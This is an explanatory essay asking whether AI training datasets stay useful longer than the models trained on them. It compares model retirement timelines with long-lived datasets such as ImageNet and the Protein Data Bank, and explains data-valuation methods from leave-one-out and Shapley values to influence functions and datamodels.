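# Do Training Datasets Outlast Models as the Lasting Asset in AI Development?

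## What does it mean for a dataset to outlast a model?

A training dataset is a collection of examples that an AI model learns from, such as text, images, measurements or records of finished tasks. Developers usually replace their models within months, but some of the datasets behind those models have been in use for more than ten years. This contrast has led to the popular idea that the data is the lasting asset and the models made from it are disposable. The idea is relevant to where a company should invest. It is also relevant to regulation, since a rule about one model stops mattering when that model is retired, while a rule about the data could continue to affect its successors.

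### From data to weights

A model consists of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Before training, the weights are random and so is the model's output. The training algorithm has two parts. The architecture determines how the weights combine to turn an input into an output, and the training method determines how the weights change in response to error. When a language model is trained on a passage from the dataset, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and the training method then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. This process repeats through trillions of words. Computing power, or compute, limits how many weights the model can have and how many of these corrections a developer can make.

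Training produces a set of weights and leaves the dataset unchanged. The weights work only with the architecture that produced them, so a developer who changes the architecture generally has to train again on the data. This is the basic reason to expect datasets to outlast models.

Each stage of training uses different kinds of data. Pretraining comes first and uses enormous amounts of general material, mostly from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images for a model that will work with doctors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.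 The reward may come from people who judge the outputs, or from an automatic check on whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. The data behind a current model is therefore a mixture of web text, written demonstrations, human judgements and tasks with scoring attached, and there is no reason to assume that these all become outdated at the same rate.

### An asset that does not wear out

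Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Data is nonrival, and copying it costs almost nothing. Their example is a collection of a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at the same time without diminishing it.

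Weights, like data, are nonrival. They are stored in a file, and a model from 2020 will behave in 2040 just as it did when it was released. Developers retire it because something better has come along. Data and weights both lose value mainly through obsolescence, so physical durability doesn't determine which is the more lasting asset.

Excludability, an owner's ability to keep others from using something, is less clear-cut for data. Jones and Tonetti observe that firms can encrypt data and monitor who accesses it, whereas engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Hence the methods of machine learning are public, while each maker of self-driving cars guards its own driving records. But a stolen copy of a dataset is as useful as the original. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data only partially excludable. Buyers cannot judge a dataset's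 quality without examining it, they explain, but a seller who lets them examine it also lets them copy it. Others can also gain some of the data's value from the finished model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the original model is closed.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that data does not depreciate through use but can lose value through replication. This loss hurts the owner but leaves the data as useful for training as before.

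### Three things "outlast" can mean

Because of that peculiarity, the claim that a dataset outlasts a model needs splitting. It can mean that the dataset stays in use, so that people still train on it. It can mean that the dataset still improves the next model, which does better with it than without it. Or it can mean that the dataset still earns, through licence fees or through an advantage over rivals who lack it. (Market prices and the service lives that accountants assign bear mostly on earning.)

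Suppose a textbook publisher assembles 50,000 worked chemistry problems and licenses them to one AI developer for a yearly fee. Two years later, somebody posts the whole set online. Every developer then trains on it and gets models that are better at chemistry, but the publisher loses its fee and the first developer loses its lead. The dataset is still used and still improves models, but it no longer earns money. Five years on, models may learn the same chemistry from other sources. The problems could easily stay in the training mix because leaving them in adds almost nothing to the cost of training, so their continued use would not be evidence that they still have any value.

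### Where the claim comes from

An early and much simpler version of the argument appeared in 2016 in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, which the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote for the online magazine Edge. He reviewed the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and asked how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were when each advance came.

| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Data and its age |
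|---|---|---|
| 1994: recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages, under 1 year |
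| 2011: IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| 2015: DeepMind's software plays 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets were under 3. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a large, good dataset is available, and that a lack of such datasets may have limited progress.

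The table is striking, but it has only six cases, which he chose for their fame. It leaves out datasets that led nowhere and advances that needed no new data. His dating also widens the gap between the ages in the two columns. In five of the six rows, the system used a "variant" of the named algorithm, but he gave the age of the original. GoogLeNet's network design, for example, was new in 2014. He dated Watson's documents, however, by their latest update, although Wikipedia was ten years old by then and Project Gutenberg, another source, was far older. The gap would have been narrower if he had dated both columns by first appearance, or both by the version used.

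Two rows fit the argument badly. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search on special hardware and says learning did not play a big role, which makes the grandmaster games a doubtful "key dataset". The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of playable games, and the program produced its own examples by playing them. Without those two rows, the averages are 18 years and 2 years, so the pattern still holds, but it rests on four cases.

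A lack of suitable hardware is a rival explanation for the long wait. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that deep neural networks went unused for about three decades largely because ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication they depend on. Then researchers repurposed graphics chips, which were good at it. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, and a paper a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Her account does little to explain speech in 1994 or translation in 2005, but it applies to the neural-network cases. In those, a new dataset and suitable hardware arrived at about the same time, so the table does not separate their effects.

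A bigger problem with citing the essay on durability is that a short delay only measures how new the data was when the advance came. The table doesn't track whether a dataset was still useful five or ten years later. It does show algorithms still working when they were 10 to 25 years old, so if it is evidence about lasting value at all, it favours algorithms. It also leaves out model weights, which are the part that developers replace. Wissner-Gross argued only that good data was scarce, and a lack of data can delay an advance even if the data doesn't stay useful for long.

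### The dataset as the model

James Betker's blog post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) comes closer to a claim about durability. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker had noticed how alike they all turned out. He wrote that, given enough weights and training time, models with quite different architectures converged to the same point when trained on the same dataset, and that image generators of two different designs produced the same images. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else."

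If that is right, a dataset carries over more or less intact from one architecture to the next, which is the step missing from Wissner-Gross's comparison. But the evidence is one practitioner's impression, without measurements, and the claim depends heavily on models having enough weights and training time. Convergence also has a drawback for data owners. If every large enough model ends up in the same place, the dataset limits how good any of them can get, and going further takes different data.

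*There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 Freethink essay, ties four breakthroughs to four new sources of data: labelled images, the text of the web, human ratings of answers, and automatic checkers such as compilers. It also describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer, the architecture of most language models, and ended up with roughly equal performance on the same data. On this account, progress comes from finding the next source of data, which is a reason to value data in general but only a weak reason to value the data one already has.

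In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren notes that Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite a practically identical architecture and training setup, and attributes the gain almost entirely to larger and better-targeted datasets. If this is right, data matters enormously, but Llama 2's own dataset has been surpassed. The more that progress comes from better datasets, the faster any particular dataset becomes outdated.

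### The case for computation

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, win in the long run. Building human knowledge into a system helps for a while, he says, but progress then stalls until someone scales up a method that does without it. Go is the clearest example for datasets. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and played better, so a change of algorithm made the records of expert games unnecessary.

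The essay credits gains in speech recognition partly to "huge training sets", so it is not an attack on data. The dispute is over whether human text belongs with the hand-built knowledge that eventually gets in the way. Sutton increasingly thinks it does. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. In August 2026, on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scaled superbly with computation but then reached the limits of the internet's data. He also expects that people will one day copy a trained agent and let it keep learning, instead of paying to retrain from the internet each time. If that happens, developers would keep the weights and use the dataset only once, the reverse of the popular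 idea.

That is a forecast, and current practice does not yet match it. Developers of general-purpose models pretrain on human text and then run reinforcement learning on top. In their interview, Dwarkesh Patel replied to Sutton that human text may be the starting point that makes learning from experience workable. Go also suits self-play unusually well because it has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and most of what people want from a language model has neither.

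A more practical objection comes from Holland Michel (2023). *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, his paper for the think tank Chatham House, disputes the belief that a state needs large holdings of data to succeed in AI. He argues that data has to fit its purpose. A system for medical triage needs records that resemble its future patients, and even records from a hospital elsewhere in the same country might make it worse. The fit also decays as the world changes, a process known as distribution shift. He adds that collecting data is much cheaper and easier than turning it into an advantage, which bears directly on whether a dataset earns a return. His best examples are systems that make predictions about a particular population, such as a hospital's patients. The argument hardly applies to mathematics, because a solved equation does not go stale in that way.

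### Change the algorithm, hold the data

Betker and Sutton disagree about how useful a dataset remains when the learning algorithm changes. Experiments can test this by changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. Beren proposes a version that holds compute fixed and trains an architecture and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025 on data from each year, to see where the gains come from.

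Holding the data fixed is only half of the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) examined about a hundred computer vision models on a single dataset, ImageNet, and estimated that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. This shows that researchers got much better at learning from the same images. It does not show what the images were worth, because that takes a second run in which the new algorithm has to manage without them. Write *S*(*A*, *M*) for the score of a model that algorithm *A* produces from a body of data *M*. The worth of a dataset *D* within *M* is then

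*V*(*D*, *A*) = *S*(*A*, *M*) − *S*(*A*, *M* without *D*),

which is its marginal value, or what it adds to the data already there. A dataset outlasts an algorithm, in the sense of still improving the next model, if *V* stays well above zero when a new algorithm takes the place of *A*. Scores can rise from one generation to the next while *V* falls to nothing, as seems to have happened with the records of human Go games.

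## How long do models and datasets stay in use?

Use is the easiest of the three kinds of lasting to check, because developers announce when they release and retire models, and researchers usually name the public datasets they train on. Some datasets have clearly been in use for much longer than any leading model. The size of the gap depends on which datasets and models are compared, and on what counts as the end of a model's life.

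### Three endings for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced it as the company's main model with GPT-5.2 on December 11. It removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced that January. Other companies could still build products on GPT-5 through the API, which lets software send requests to a model, but OpenAI plans to shut it down there on December 11, 2026. GPT-5's lifespan is therefore four, six or sixteen months, depending on whether one counts its time as the main model, in ChatGPT or in the API.

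Whether a model pays for itself depends mostly on its four months as flagship. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that GPT-5 did not. They had figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they counted all its sales in that period. Monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, averaging about $1.5 billion over the four months and totaling $6 billion. They based the cost of running the models on a reported margin of 33% on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies about $8.8 billion of computing for the whole year. The four months' share, with some servers and networking added, was a little over $4 billion. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, nearly all of which would go on staff, marketing and administration.

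They put OpenAI's research and development spending at $15 billion for 2025 and assumed that work on GPT-5 began after the April release of o3, an earlier reasoning model. Because spending was growing quickly, they assigned about 35% of the year's total to the four months between that release and GPT-5's launch. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion in those months and made $2 billion in the four months after the launch.

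The $5 billion is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It leaves out the costs of earlier models such as o1, which probably contributed to GPT-5, but it charges GPT-5 for all of the research, part of which will also help later models. When Sevilla and colleagues added the first three months of GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and costs to over $7 billion, and they thought three more months might close the gap. The size of the loss depends a lot on where one model is taken to end and the next to begin.

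Their breakdown of the $15 billion also bears on what a developer can reuse. Computing for research took $8.3 billion, while data took about $1 billion, including payments to human experts and for simulated training tasks. Even if OpenAI reuses every purchased example in its next model, it still has to pay for most of the computing again. (Web text hardly appears in the bill, since it costs little to collect, so spending is a poor guide to how much the data contributed.)

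Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and such changes are now routine. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one figure per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead, setting a new record in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

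The seven-week figure measures competition between models more than their usefulness. The Decoder notes that new leaders now appear more often but improve less on their predecessors, so a model that drops to second place may be almost as good as the new leader. Customers often keep using it for another year or more.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven models with dates in their names that the company retired between July 2025 and November 2026. They stayed available for 12 to 25 months after those dates, with a median of 14. The models from early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months and the models from 2025 only 12 to 14, so models appear to be staying available for less time.

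Google has replaced some models faster. Its release notes show that it replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes those notes, shows Google sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to a newer model from December 15, 2026, nine weeks after Argon came out. Argon was hardly obsolete, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) had placed it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index in the October *Epoch Brief*.

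| Model | Released | Withdrawn from the developer's API | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
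| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 2 |

Companies sometimes retire models that people still want to use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected, partly because they preferred it. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. An old model in service occupies chips that a better one could use, whereas storing an old dataset costs very little. Part of the gap in lifespans therefore comes from running costs and would exist even if models and datasets lost their usefulness at the same speed.

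AI chips also outlast models. Epoch AI looked at five AI chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, and measured the time from each chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years.

### What outlives a retired model

A developer keeps what it learned while building a model, including which experiments failed. Sevilla and colleagues could not cleanly assign this research to GPT-5. The developer may also have trained the new model on the old one's outputs, a method called distillation.

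A model's weights often stay in use under another name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model made by further training V3's base weights with reinforcement learning. Sevilla and colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as a single model but counted GPT-5.2 as a new one, because it had more recent knowledge and apparently a new architecture. Since a developer can base several releases on one pretraining run, counting product names exaggerates how quickly developers replace weights.

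Some closed models are also kept in storage after they are retired. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it will preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Customers cannot use those models in the meantime.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide when people stop using the model. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that turns text into numerical representations for tasks such as search and classification. It was still among the most downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform in 2025, with tens of millions of downloads a month. Many of those downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, so they overstate the number of users, but plenty of working software evidently still depends on BERT. BookCorpus,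 a collection of self-published novels that was one of BERT's two training sources, is no longer available from the researchers who assembled it, and people who want it rely on copies and reconstructions.

Specialised models can also last a long time. Biologists still use AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021 to predict the shapes of proteins. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists acknowledged using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The idea that models last only months applies to general-purpose language models competing commercially, not to all models.

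### Three long-lived datasets

ImageNet is the best example of a fixed dataset that has served several generations of models. Researchers trained three quite different kinds of model on it within ten years. Deng and colleagues introduced it in 2009 and gathered about 14 million photographs around 2010, which paid online workers sorted into some 22,000 categories. A yearly competition used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories, for training. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won it with a convolutional network, which scans an image with small repeated filters. Their error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer on the full collection, and in 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI used the competition images to train diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

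The Google experiments also show ImageNet's limits as training data. Transformers trained only on the competition images did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but outperformed them after pretraining on a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Researchers kept using ImageNet anyway, increasingly as a benchmark for comparing new methods with ten years of published results. It could therefore still appear in new papers even if training on it added almost nothing to a large modern image model.

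Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied large parts of the public web since 2008 and gives the copies away. Pennington, Socher and Manning used it in 2014 for GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and predates the transformer. By 2020, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION extracted more than five billion links to captioned images from it, and part of that collection was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers have kept filtering the same crawls with better methods. FineWeb, a text dataset from 2024, includes pages that Common Crawl collected eleven years earlier, in 2013, along with much newer ones.

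The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven protein structures, each an experimentally determined map of a protein's atoms. For decades scientists used the archive to model unknown proteins on known relatives. DeepMind then trained three versions of AlphaFold on it, changing the algorithm substantially each time. The first, a convolutional network, entered a prediction contest in 2018. AlphaFold 2 had a new architecture built on attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, and was trained on structures released by April 2018, together with predictions from an earlier version of itself. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, used a diffusion method to produce the final shape and was trained on structures released up to September 2021.

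This archive should keep its value because a protein's structure does not change over the years the way a hospital's patient population does, so a correct measurement from 1985 is still correct. The archive would also be expensive to replace. Its managers in the United States have estimated the cost at around $100,000 per structure. Of the three datasets, the Protein Data Bank is the strongest evidence that old data can still improve a new model, because AlphaFold had no comparable source of experimental structures.

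The Protein Data Bank dates from 1971 and Common Crawl from 2008, but the versions that trained recent models have little in common with the originals. The Protein Data Bank passed 200,000 structures in 2023, and Common Crawl adds billions of pages a month. In both cases, the institution that collects the data is what has lasted. If a collection that grows every month counts as one dataset, then a model family that a company retrains every few months could reasonably count as one model. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT series has lasted since 2018, which is still shorter than the life of either archive.

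The second is that researchers can get all three free of charge. Their long lives therefore show that people kept using them and, in the case of proteins, that the data stayed useful, but not that a dataset can keep earning money for its owner. Free access is probably part of why they lasted, since a dataset that anyone can download is more likely to become the standard for comparison.

### The datasets that dropped out

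ImageNet is famous because it stayed in use. Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster studied datasets more broadly in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records of which ones machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that papers in most research areas were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Researchers also often borrowed datasets built for a different task, and datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets and less concentration.

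Their figures cover the years before chatbots and mostly describe datasets that researchers used to compare methods. Later work suggests that the training data for language models was similarly concentrated. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. Although language research may have had many datasets for testing, most of these models drew on the same source of text for training.

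Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) measured activity across the Hugging Face platform, which at the time held about 348,000 models and 66,000 datasets. Over 70% of the models had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. Dataset activity was also heavily skewed. Most uploaded datasets, unlike ImageNet, therefore get little use even when they are new.

Other datasets become popular but fade quickly. In 2018 Wang and colleagues released GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that most language researchers soon adopted. Within about a year models had passed its human baseline, and the group published a harder replacement called SuperGLUE. GLUE was central to the field for about as long as GPT-4 led the capabilities index. Test sets are an extreme case because they become less useful as models improve, but Koch's records and ImageNet's later history also involve datasets used as tests.

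Long use is not a reliable sign of quality. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of German bank records from 1994 that researchers use to practise predicting credit risk. Its documentation mixes up or misdescribes the categories of eight variables. For example, it lists the wrong code for people who rent their home. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty one had already spread widely through machine-learning research. Iris, a small table of flower measurements and one of the most popular teaching datasets, circulated for years in several versions with different numbers, so accuracy figures from different papers are not necessarily comparable. Habit seems to explain the long use of both datasets better than usefulness does. Some datasets have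 stayed in use even after their creators retracted them.

Comparing ImageNet with an average language model introduces survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 datasets in one year and five are still in use fifteen years later. Anyone who looks only at those five will conclude that datasets last for fifteen years, when 99.5% of them did not. A fairer comparison sets famous datasets against famous models, and ordinary datasets against ordinary models. ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank still come out ahead of BERT and AlphaFold 2, but by a much smaller margin than against a flagship chatbot, and BERT and AlphaFold 2 have had less time to build a record of use. Most datasets and models have almost no users at any age, so there is hardly a lifespan to compare.

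The best evidence would come from tracking every dataset and every model from the same year until people stopped using them. Models are easier to track, at least those from large companies, which publish shutdown dates. Most datasets go out of use without an announcement. Longjohn and colleagues point out that machine-learning datasets often lack a permanent identifier and exist only on GitHub or a researcher's own web page, and that papers refer to them by inconsistent names. When such a page goes offline, the dataset usually disappears with no record of the date.

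## How is the value of training data measured?

Testing whether a dataset still improves models requires comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it, since long use alone does not show that it helps. The methods that grew out of this comparison are called data valuation. Researchers developed most of them on small models that they could retrain thousands of times. Nobody can retrain a large language model that often, so much of the recent work tries to estimate what retraining would have shown.

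### Leave-one-out

The simplest of these methods is the marginal value *V*(*D*, *A*), usually called leave-one-out. If the learning algorithm is fixed, the notation can omit it. *S*(*T*) is then the test score of a model trained on the collection *T*, and the value of source *i* in the full collection *M* is *S*(*M*) − *S*(*M* without *i*).

A source can be a single photograph or an archive of a billion pages. The main problem with this method is duplicates. Suppose a developer has three sources. A and B are large general collections with nearly the same content, and C is a small set written by experts. The developer trains a model on every combination of the three, once with an old learner and again with a new one.

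| Training data | Score, old learner | Score, new learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 40 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 30 |
| A and B | 44 | 61 |
| A and C | 60 | 85 |
| B and C | 60 | 85 |
| A, B and C | 64 | 86 |

With the old learner, all three sources score 64. Dropping A lowers the score to 60, so A is worth 4 points. B is also worth 4, and C is worth 20. A developer using these figures might drop both A and B and expect to lose 8 points, but the score would fall by 54, to 10. Dropping A has little effect only if B remains to replace it.

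### The Data Shapley value

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took a remedy from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among the people who took part. Ghorbani and Zou treated each data source as a participant and the model's score as the proceeds. They asked for a method in which a source that never changes the score gets zero, two sources that always contribute equally get equal values, and values add up when the score is itself a sum, for instance over test questions. Apart from a constant multiplier, only one formula meets these conditions:

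φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(*T* + *i*) − *S*(*T*)] / *N*(*T*).

Here *n* is the number of sources. The sum runs over every group *T* of the other sources, including the empty group, and *N*(*T*) is the number of these groups that are the same size as *T*. Setting the multiplier to 1/*n* makes the values add up to the full score.

Averaging source *i*'s contribution over every possible order of adding the sources gives the same number. Three sources have six orders. With the old learner, A is added first in two of them and contributes 40 each time. It contributes 50 in the one order where it follows C alone, and 4 in the one where it follows B alone. In the remaining two orders it is added last and contributes 4. The average is 142/6, or 23.7, and B gets the same. C contributes 10 in the two orders where it is first and 20 in the other four, so its value is 16.7. Without B, A would be worth 45,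 so the near-copy roughly halves A's value, though A itself is unchanged.

The drawback is the number of training runs, which is seven for three sources and over a million for twenty. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders of the sources. For each order, they added the sources one at a time, retrained after each addition, and stopped once the score was close to the full-data score.

In one experiment, researchers valued records from 22 British health centres as training data for a model that predicts colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its records tended to make the model worse. The researchers thought this was probably because age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the general population, but the ages of healthy people and patients in the Nottingham records did not differ significantly. The records may still have been accurate,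 and a test set with the same age pattern might have given them a positive value.

### The same sources under a new learner

When the developer switches to the new learner, the two methods disagree about what happened to A.

| Source | Leave-one-out, old | Leave-one-out, new | Shapley, old | Shapley, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 23.7 | 29.7 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 23.7 | 29.7 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

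With the new learner, A's leave-one-out value fell by three quarters, from 4 to 1, while its Data Shapley value rose by a quarter. As a share of the total score, its Shapley value slipped from 37% to just under 35%. All of these figures are correct, but their relevance depends on what data a developer already holds. The drop from 4 to 1 is relevant to a developer who holds B and is deciding whether to renew a licence for A. It is irrelevant to a developer who holds only C, because adding A would bring 50 points with the old learner and 55 with the new.

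The value of data therefore always depends on the learner, the task and the other data held. Ghorbani and Zou note that a record might matter more to a simple statistical model than to a neural network, and that a patient's history might be worth more for predicting the age at which a disease starts than for predicting whether it starts. Showing that a dataset has kept its value requires changing the learner while holding the task and the other data fixed, and treating duplicates as one source. Removing A and B together lowers performance by 54 points with the old learner and 56 with the new, so the content they share has kept its value, although each file looks nearly worthless by its own leave-one-out figure.

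### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, are a way to estimate leave-one-out values without retraining. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient on a training example *z* and *g*(*q*) for the gradient on a test question *q*. The influence of *z* on *q* is, up to a constant,

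*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

*H*, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying *g*(*z*) by the inverse of *H* estimates how far the weights would move if *z* counted for slightly less. Multiplying the result by *g*(*q*) turns that movement into a change in loss on the test question. A high score means the model would do worse on *q* without *z*.

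This formula works well for simple models such as linear regression, but neural networks usually violate its assumptions, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains. It requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, where the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. For a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian would also have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical version of the formula approximates it.

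Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, made the calculation much faster by compressing the gradients and saving them to disk. They scored a billion tokens of web text for the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimated that the best earlier method would have needed 11,300 hours on a high-end chip to score that text against 256 test examples. Their method did the comparisons almost 6,500 times faster but needed 3.5 terabytes of storage. They tested its accuracy by retraining models, but only small ones, up to GPT-2. For Llama they looked at whether the top-scoring passages resembled the model's output, which is a much weaker check.

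### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the expensive route and retrained. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and recorded how each classifier did on a given test image. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the result from a list of which photographs were in the half:

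predicted result = θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + … + θₙ*x*ₙ.

Each *x* is 1 if that photograph was in the training half and 0 if not, and each θ is that photograph's weight for this one test image. The result can be the model's loss, but Ilyas and colleagues used the margin by which the right answer beat its closest rival. Although the formula is only a sum, its predictions correlated with the actual results at above 0.99. They also found that, for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs made the classifier get the image wrong. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, so the 300,000 runs would take about a week on a machine with eight chips. The same procedure is not feasible for a language model that takes weeks to train once.

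What does carry over is a way of grading cheaper methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, which works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its actual loss on a test example.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the values that the method gave to the examples in the subset.
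4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. A reliable estimate requires training 100 to 500 models.

The developer's three sources give a simple example, with test scores in place of losses. For the old learner trained on each possible pair, adding up Shapley values predicts 47.3 for A and B and 40.3 for either pair that includes C. The actual scores are 44 for A and B and 60 for the other two pairs, so the predicted order is backwards and the result is −1. Leave-one-out values predict 8 for A and B and 24 for the others, which are far too low but in the right order, so the result is 1. With single sources instead of pairs, Shapley values get 1 and leave-one-out values get −1. A high result is therefore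 evidence for a method only at subset sizes close to the ones tested, and it doesn't measure whether the predicted amounts are right.

Most methods that need little computation score poorly on neural networks. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the score, replaces the network with a simpler model whose influences are easy to calculate. It matched datamodels on small tasks with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. According to the theoretical analysis in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this simplification causes substantial errors but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones. The analysis also finds that compressing the gradients too far can erase even this distinction.

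The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has the best scores so far. It starts from the finished model's loss on a test example and differentiates backwards through every training step to find how that loss depends on each training example. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

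Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data each time, and they fixed the random choices made in training so that the same data always gave the same model. Their prediction is a linear extrapolation from the full dataset, which is safe for small removals. Valuing an entire archive means predicting the effect of a large removal, where the extrapolation can be far off. For the developer above, extrapolating from the removal of A alone and B alone would predict a drop of 8 points from removing both, but the actual drop is 54.

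The method also needs a separate pass back through training for every test prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026) reduce the number of passes by measuring a well-chosen mixture of predictions in each pass, then reconstructing the individual ones. They tested this on a language model with 92 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

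### Valuing data during one training run

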